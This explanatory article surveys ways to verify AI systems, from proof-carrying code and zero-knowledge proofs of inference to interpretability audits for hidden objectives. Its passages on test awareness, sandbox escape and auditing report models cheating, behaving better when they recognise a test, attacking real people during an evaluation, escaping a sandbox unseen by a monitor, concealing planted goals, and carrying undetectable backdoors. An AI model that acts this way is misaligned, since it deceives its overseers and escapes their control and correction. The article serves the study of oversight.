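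Each of these models can do only one task. Amit and colleagues' methods require separate training for every ability, and the team leaves building a general model that can satisfy many checkers to future work. Proof assistants partly solve this problem, since one small checker can handle proofs about numbers, programs or circuits. A model that writes proofs in Lean can be seen as self-proving, but someone has to state each question in Lean first.

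### Code that carries a proof

A GCD certificate covers one pair of numbers. A user who plans to run a program on a million pairs would rather have a proof about the program. George Necula developed this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), for computers that receive programs from strangers. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only the memory assigned to it, and the sender attaches a proof to the code. The receiver's computer uses the code to derive a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. It then checks that the attached proof establishes this formula.

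The receiver does not need to know who wrote the code or whether anyone altered it on the way. Changing the code normally changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. In 1996 Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on small programs that filter network traffic. Producing the proofs was the hard part, but checking each one took only one to three milliseconds, after which the filters could run at full speed without further safety checks.

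AI models can now do much of that work. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that developers use their most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them out as ordinary programs with proofs, then deploy those programs instead of the networks. In what he calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification, the AI writes both the code and the proof, and a proof checker of about 300 lines validates the result.

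According to Tegmark, by November 2025 models succeeded at vericoding on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. When people supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. A failure means that the model found no acceptable proof, not that a wrong program passed the check. Models have improved since then, and in 2026 Philipp's AI agents wrote a verified LRAT checker, which is vericoding on a practical scale.

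The case for certificates depends heavily on how many of a network's abilities can be turned into programs. People can write down only a modest part of what they know, and Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence. If he is right, the method will become more useful as models become more powerful. Recognising a face is harder to certify than flying a rocket, because nobody has specified what makes a picture show a particular person.

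Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, extends the approach from programs to the actions of AI agents, such as paying an invoice. The agent would have to attach a proof that the action complies with a formal policy. Gabbay translates the policy into a polynomial that is zero when the policy holds and positive otherwise. An equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose that a payment *a* must equal the invoice *i* and go to account 17 or account 23. With *p* for the account number, the policy becomes

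(*a* − *i*)² + (*p* − 17)² × (*p* − 23)² = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both terms are zero. Cryptographic methods can then prove that the equation holds without revealing the amounts.

Koomullil tested a related scheme, in which Lean checks the conditions for each action, on file operations in a closed test environment. It blocked no legitimate actions and 67 per cent of the injected unsafe ones, compared with 28 per cent for a list of forbidden patterns. The scheme fell short of its 95 per cent target because the stated conditions did not cover the remaining unsafe actions.

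### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious proposal is to use certificates for AI systems that act in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a power grid, the certificate might show that the probability of a blackout stays below a stated limit.

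Engineers already use certificates of this kind for control systems. Let *x* be a machine's signed distance from its target, and suppose that the controller turns *x* into −0.8*x* at every step. Simulations can test only some starting points. The function V(*x*) = *x*², called a Lyapunov function, proves that the machine approaches the target from all of them, because V falls to 0.64*x*² after each step. For complicated systems, such a function is often too hard to find by hand, but a neural network can learn a candidate, which a small checker then tests. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes this approach as a promising way to certify systems whose controllers are themselves neural networks. The guarantee still depends on the world model being accurate. If the real machine turned *x* into −1.1*x*, it would swing further from its target at every step.

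Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that it had cancelled a machine-learning project because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. The project's £18 million went instead to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann adds that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become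 less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

There is good evidence that verified software resists attack. In an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with its size, and ARIA wants to know whether AI can reduce it. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that a separate team will attack each result. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of the first round. The programme ends in late 2027 and lists power grids and medical devices for later. For now it will mainly test whether AI makes verified software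 practical to build, a narrower question than whether certificates can make a powerful AI safe to deploy.

Dalrymple also sees an advantage for training, because a model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the general problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Ammann is more cautious. The checker removes the need to trust the AI agents' proofs, but she expects the programme's benefits to depend on how reliable and well aligned the agents are.

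### Proving that a computation was run

Most people use large AI models over the internet and cannot see which model answers, so a provider could save money by substituting a smaller one. To rule this out, the provider can publish a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that input. Many of these proofs are zero-knowledge, which means they reveal nothing else about the weights.

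Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a checker confirm a sum without adding it up. For example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*. The prover claims that the four values of *g* with *x* and *y* each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
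2. The checker draws a random value for *x*, say 7. The formula gives 38 there, so the prover must now show that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 38.
3. The prover sends *g*(7, *y*) = 10*y* + 14. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 24, which add up to 38.
4. The checker draws a random value for *y*, say 4. The formula gives 54, and the checker calculates *g*(7, 4) itself, which is also 54.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. The wrong formula and the correct one describe different straight lines, which meet in at most one point. Unless the checker draws that point, the prover is left with another false claim, which the checker's own calculation exposes at the end. Real proofs draw from so many numbers that the chance of hitting such a point is negligible. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The checker does not have the model's weights,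 so in the last step the prover supplies the value the checker needs, with evidence that it fits the commitment.

Checking a proof usually takes a few seconds at most, but producing one takes much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares published systems. One of the best known, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 0.39 seconds per token. The fastest figure for a large model comes from the company Attestable, which proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single GPU. Adjusted for model size, that is about 50 times faster than zkLLM. By the same measure, *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge. It takes 15 to 24 seconds to prove 1,000 tokens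 from a model with 32 billion parameters.

The time a certificate takes varies widely with the method and the length of the text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on an ordinary processor. A run of 32 tokens took only 1.8 times as long as a run of 4, so much of the time does not depend on length.

Proofs of training remain much further from everyday use. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves single steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small set of added weights in an existing model. Proving each step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU two to four weeks.

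A proof of this kind would not make the answer more likely to be right, even if producing it took no extra computation. If the advertised model gets a date wrong, the provider can still prove that the model produced that answer. The proof protects a customer from a dishonest provider, and it could let a regulator confirm that a company is using the model that passed inspection. It also depends on cryptographic assumptions, so unlike the GCD certificate, it offers no protection against a prover with unlimited computing power.

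Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, accept an even weaker guarantee in return for speed. In their scheme, the provider commits to every activation in the network. The checker picks a random neuron in the output layer and recalculates its activation from the weights and the neurons that feed it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the process back to the input. Checking isolated neurons would not be enough, because a substituted model often differs noticeably only in the later layers.

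This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, and in the experiments it detected every substituted model whose behaviour differed substantially from the original. A cheating provider could also try to forge activations that fit the real weights along most paths. All the forgeries that Anchuri and colleagues attempted failed, but they only conjecture that forging is hard in general, so the method isn't guaranteed to be sound against every prover.

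## The case for looking inside the model

Every certificate described so far proves a claim that someone thought to state, such as that two factors multiply to RSA-896 or that a formula has no solution. A model's goal is harder to certify because it is part of the mechanism that produces the answers, and it may not affect them until the model faces a situation that nobody has checked.

The invented software-writing model, whose hidden goal is to keep itself running, can be hard to distinguish from one that has simply learned to do what customers ask. As long as good work serves both goals, the two models can give the same answers, with the same valid certificates, to every question they are asked, so nobody could tell them apart from those outputs. But if they would behave differently in some future situation, their weights already differ, because a network's weights determine how it responds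 to every possible input (or how likely each response is, if it chooses words at random). The evidence is therefore in the weights before any harm occurs, and most of the disagreement about interpretability is over whether anyone can extract it.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made the case for interpretability to a wide audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and he set a target of having methods by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems". He also cited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, who often says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

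Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the same point about developers: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want auditors, insurers and buyers to be able to "verify internal alignment, not just behavioral compliance". But Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether today's interpretability methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

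### Test awareness

More testing can expose a model's bad behaviour if that behaviour occurs at random. If it occurs in one run in a million, 10,000 test runs have about a 1 per cent chance of catching it, and three million have a 95 per cent chance. But if the model with the hidden goal behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind only produce more good behaviour, and the developer becomes more confident without having learned anything.

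In 2019, the researcher Paul Christiano described the extreme case of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a huge number such as RSA-2048. Nobody can test the model on that input, because nobody knows the factors. But the model must contain some machinery for recognising them, and a developer could in principle find that machinery without seeing the input that triggers it.

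Real models recognise tests much more easily. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs in one of these examinations that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

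A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the figure alone doesn't show that the tests were misleading. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that looked for an effect on behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the model for general release, cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that offered a tempting way to do so. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

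Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that its targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain what it did.

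Developers have so far relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which is easier than looking inside the model. The chain of thought is becoming less informative too, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found some of the changes faster than they had expected. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also asked models to break out of a weak simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs, but when it tried, it escaped undetected 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore made up about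 16 per cent of all its runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who look inside a model often start with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model registers that it is in a test:

1. The developer collects prompts from tests and prompts from real use, and labels them.
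2. The model processes each prompt, and the developer saves the activations from one layer as a list of numbers.
3. A fitting procedure finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for tests and low for real use.
4. The developer tries the result on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

With only two neurons, two test prompts might produce the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two real prompts (1, 3) and (2, 4). Multiplying the first activation by 1 and the second by −1, then adding, gives 2 for both test prompts and −2 for both real ones, so a sum above zero indicates a test.

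A probe's success in step 4 is evidence that this layer contains information a simple rule can use to separate the two groups. The model itself might not use that information. The probe may also have picked up some other difference between the groups, such as length, if the test prompts were all shorter than the real ones. One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. If that probe does almost as well, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

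A probe detects only what the developer thought to look for, which is a handicap when the model's goal is unknown. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of active concepts without anyone naming them in advance. Researchers cannot get this list by reading single neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network uses overlapping patterns of activation to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

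Suppose that two neurons represent three concepts, with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (1.2, 1.6), they could be 1.2 of A plus 1.6 of B, or simply 2 of C. A sparse autoencoder favours the second description because it uses less. The autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations *h* of one layer:

- The encoder computes the strength of each feature, *f* = φ(*Wh* + *b*), where φ is a rule that sets many of the strengths to zero.
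- The decoder rebuilds the activations from the features, *h* ≈ *Vf* + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *V* and *c* to reduce the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty for using features. In the example, the penalty might be the sum of the strengths, which is 2.8 for A and B together and 2 for C. After training, another model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds to passages about bridges gets the label "bridges".

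The list supports the claim that the layer's activations on a given input are close to a sum of these features. Both the reconstruction of the activations and the label on each feature are approximate. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers had extracted features this way from models with billions of weights.

### Attribution graphs and interventions

A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. An attribution graph traces these connections for a single prompt. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a computation instead of rebuilding its input. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part called the MLP, which processes each word separately. To draw a graph, researchers proceed as follows:

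1. They replace every MLP with a transcoder, so that the computation runs through labelled features.
2. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever a transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The substitute network then gives exactly the original answer.
3. They hold the attention pattern fixed and calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.4 adds 0.8.
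4. They discard the small contributions and draw the rest, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". The model had apparently identified the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

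Such a graph is a hypothesis about how the model produced one answer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the corrections in step 2 partly defeat the purpose of finding the mechanism the model uses in general, because they fit one input at a time.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have changed it.

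Sengupta and colleagues describe the most common intervention, activation patching. Suppose a score is positive when the model prefers "Austin" and negative when it prefers "Sacramento", and that it is 4 for a prompt about Dallas and −4 for the same prompt about Oakland. The researcher runs the Oakland prompt again, but copies in one component's activations from the Dallas run. If the score rises to 2, the component has restored 6 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts, or 75 per cent. Copying in a component's activations tests whether it is enough to change the answer, and removing them tests whether the model needs it.

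An intervention supports the claim that a component helps cause a behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the other methods support. But the claim covers only the prompts the researcher tried. A network can also have a second route to the same answer, which takes over when the first is blocked.

### Four teams and a concealed objective

The best-known attempt to find a hidden goal with these tools is an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to discover it.

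The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving recipes of every kind higher scores if they included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It went on to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had learned something more general than a set of habits. Its goal was to give answers it predicted reward models would score highly, and further training taught it not to reveal this.

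Researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and four teams searched the model for anything worrying without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, tricks to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

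The result shows that people can find a concealed objective that they know nothing about beforehand. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the three successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and the fourth had neither. The training data contained documents that described the flaws, so a team that found them had most of the answer. The same research introduced a method that needs no access to the internals: having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model trained to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else.

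### AuditBench

One model and four teams are too few to show which tools work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models to have these behaviours, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. Many of these models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder and a tougher method.

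The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it could name ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools. A "helper" is another model that writes many different prompts for the investigator.

| Tool | Access to internals | Success rate |
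|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | no | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with a helper | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | no | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the tools in the second, third and fourth rows did no better than ordinary chat. Petri did worse overall but had different strengths. It exposed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat.

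Tools that read or change a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained more mildly against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models trained harder against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the investigator less successful. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit with any type of model, and neither did the logit lens, which turns the activations of a middle layer directly into predictions of the next word. The most useful internal tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words, and a form of steering towards confession.

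On this evidence, better questioning helps more than access to the internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator was partly responsible for this result. Sometimes a tool produced a good clue, but the investigator underused the tool, lost the clue among irrelevant output, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do more with the same clues. The planted behaviours may also favour questioning because the models could describe them, as their early confessions showed. A model may be unable to describe a goal that emerges from ordinary training.

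How researchers build test models also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined two published collections and found that training had often damaged the models. Two models could show a planted behaviour equally often, while one of them could no longer hold a normal conversation. Across 19 models in one collection, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damaged test models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Training on a narrow topic can have the opposite effect, because it can leave traces in the activations that make the behaviour too easy to find.

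Wang and colleagues propose blending the weights of the altered model with those of the original, to keep the behaviour but reduce the damage. They also built test models with more realistic faults, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Again, investigators' success depended on how the models had been trained, so a success rate from any of these benchmarks partly reflects the test models.

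### Audits before release

When a developer audits a new model, nobody knows the right answer, so the developer can offer an argument but not a success rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic concludes that severe pervasive misalignment that it does not know about is "very unlikely", based on four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and an assessment of the models themselves.

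Each of these four supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself. The stronger conclusion comes from combining them, which is reasonable to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. Anthropic makes a weaker claim about the context-dependent kind, that its expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low". The company changed its estimate because it had become less certain after seeing what models did in recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

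Anthropic uses internal readings to measure test awareness. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to what it did. By these scores, the awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

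Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal representations. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being in a test in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often. Questioning the model could not have produced this comparison, because a question cannot make a model stop recognising a test. This is perhaps the clearest case so far of interpretability adding something that behavioural tests lack. The result still depends on having found the right representation and on the suppression not disturbing anything else.

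### What inspection can miss

Sparse autoencoders never reproduce a layer's activations exactly, and a goal represented in the part they miss would not appear in the list of features. Barez and colleagues review other known defects. Some features never become active, several may stand for the same concept, and retraining from a different random starting point can produce a different set. Sengupta and colleagues add that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, and they warn of "explanation theater", convincing stories that fail under examination.

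Supporters can answer that an auditor can learn something important without understanding most of the network. For example, the auditor may find that a feature for deceiving the user becomes active, and that suppressing it makes the answer honest. That is right, but it helps only when the auditor finds something. An audit that finds nothing is not a certificate that the model has no hidden goal. A sound audit would let no hidden goal through, while a benchmark measures only how often auditors find the goals that researchers planted. A success rate of 58 per cent therefore has the weaknesses of any test score.

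A developer can also ruin a good audit by training against it. If a probe detects deceptive answers and training penalises the model whenever the probe responds, the model may become honest, or it may come to represent deception in a way the probe misses. The probe gives the same reading in both cases. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some methods out of training and using them only for the final audit.

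An explanation may also hold only for the inputs on which researchers tried it. Ladner and Althoff tested whether the same features stay active when the wording changes. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features that would alert an auditor. After a slight paraphrase, the most active features concern "culture" in the workplace sense, and the auditor would let the request through.

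They compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing, in five families of small open models. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Overlap was lowest for a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced it to 0.27 in the most affected layer, or eight or nine shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.05, or about two features. An autoencoder for the newer Gemma 2 did better, with an overlap of 0.62 (about 15 features) after the synonym replacement and 0.33 (about 10) after the full rephrasing.

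Part of this instability belongs to the models and not to the tools. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases, and a faithful reading ought to change when the model does. To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff measured how closely the substitute follows the model. They took the activations that paraphrases of a sentence produce, drew a region around them, and used a verification program to prove a bound δ. Nowhere in the region does any number in the reconstruction differ from the model's own by more than δ. The bound is in effect a certificate for an interpretation. (Other researchers work in the opposite direction and derive proofs about a model from an interpretation of it.)

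For GPT-2 the bound was poor in the later layers. Direct attacks found actual errors that also grew from layer to layer, so the poor bound was not due only to a weak proof. Retraining one autoencoder using the verification program cut the bound by about 90 per cent and left fewer active features to interpret, about 14 on average. Even then, the researchers could prove survival under every paraphrase in the region for only two or three of the top 20 features. The method handles one layer at a time and does not yet scale to a whole model.

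Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient algorithm can detect. For some simple kinds of network, this holds even with full access to the weights. The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training has no obvious reason to hide a goal so well. But it does rule out an efficient audit that works for every model, however much tools improve.

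In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes that he does not expect current research to produce a highly reliable way of telling whether a very capable model is deceptive. He thinks the same of methods that study only behaviour. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several that fail in different ways. His view is less optimistic than Amodei's target for 2027, although a method that detects most problems could still fall well short of what Nanda means by reliable.

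### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

If inspection cannot provide certainty, researchers have to decide how much understanding is worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his team said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if that means reading the chain of thought or just asking the model. Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the sort of work they have in mind, because it answered a practical question without anyone having to understand the rest of the network. By this standard, the AuditBench results are a reason to use more helpers and fewer autoencoders until the autoencoders improve.

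Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that fully understanding models remains the right goal. A method chosen because it does well on today's tasks may fail on a future model for reasons nobody can identify. Someone who knows how a mechanism works can better foresee faults that no benchmark tests for, and hidden goals are likely to be such faults.

The disagreement is partly about feasibility, and Gao can point to results on small networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), he and his colleagues trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. One model had to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers traced the whole computation. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from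 double marks, and an attention step carries that information to the end of the string. The model still completed the task when they disabled the rest of the network. But they had not found a way to keep models this easy to interpret beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the models that companies release have many billions of weights.

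## Proofs built from an understanding of the model

When Gao and his colleagues traced how a small network closes a quotation mark, they tested their account by running the network on examples. Other researchers want an interpretation to help them prove a statement about the network, such as "this network answers correctly on at least 95 per cent of all possible inputs". Such a proof is a certificate, so people can rely on it even if the interpretation doesn't convince them.

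A proof of this kind concerns the network's weights and covers a whole class of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried, whereas the factors of RSA-896 settle a single question.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and calculates a lower bound on its performance. A faithful explanation leads to a high bound with little computation. If the explanation is false, the bound is still true but too low to be useful. The method therefore offers some protection against what Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater".

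### The largest of K numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a very simple transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The model's task is to output the largest number in a list of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has one attention step, no MLP and, for K = 4, only 8,320 weights. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, or seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent across all lists.

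Anyone can check these answers at a glance, so the model has no practical use. The researchers wanted to know whether understanding a network would let them prove something about it with less computation than trying every input.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that computes a number from a network's weights, together with a mathematical argument that, for every possible set of weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running C on a particular network. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. If further training changes the weights, the argument still applies, so a developer only has to run C again.

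The argument serves the same purpose as the theorem behind a verified SAT checker. But Gross and colleagues wrote it on paper, not in a proof assistant, and it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. They expect existing methods could deal with the rounding.

The simplest version of C runs the network on every list and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy. It is manageable with K = 4, where there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. But each further number multiplies the count by 64, and with K = 20 there are more than 10^36 lists. Checking them all would take about 10^21 times as much computing as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. A language model with a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than 10^23 possible inputs of just five tokens.

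### How the mechanism shortens the proof

The network divides its attention among the numbers in the list and adds up their contributions in proportion. Gross and colleagues found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and that the network then copies whatever it attends to. In the list 17, 23, 50, 48, the 50 gets about 92 per cent of the attention and the 48 nearly all the rest, so the answer is 50. The copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million lists contain only those numbers.

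The most successful short proof needs only part of this account, namely that attention works like a weighted average. Take the same list and some wrong answer, say 48. The network prefers 50 to 48 if a certain sum is negative. Leaving aside the order of the numbers, the sum has the form

F + *g*(17) + *g*(23),

where F depends on the largest number and the last one, and each of the other numbers adds its own term. Now consider two simpler lists, one with 17 in both of the free places and one with 23 in both. Their sums are F + 2*g*(17) and F + 2*g*(23), and the original sum is exactly halfway between them. If the network gets both simpler lists right, both sums are negative, and so is the one in between.

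It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations, however long the list is. (The order does matter slightly, and the proof assumes the worst order each time.) The researchers call this the cubic proof. They reused it on further sets of 151 models trained for longer lists:

| K | Possible lists | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof | Accuracy that the cubic proof guarantees |
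|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 6.7 × 10^7 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 3.6 × 10^44 | 5.4 × 10^8 | 88.4% |

For K = 20, the cubic proof took less than two minutes. The guaranteed figures are lower than the true accuracies because the proof counts a list as wrong whenever it cannot show the network handles that list correctly. At K = 4, this leaves out nearly 800,000 lists, most of which the network gets right. The guarantee holds for every list the proof covers.

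### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 combinations of shortcuts that avoid going through every group of three numbers. The best of these combinations need about two million operations at K = 4, compared with 34 million for the cubic proof, but guarantee an accuracy of only about 70 per cent.

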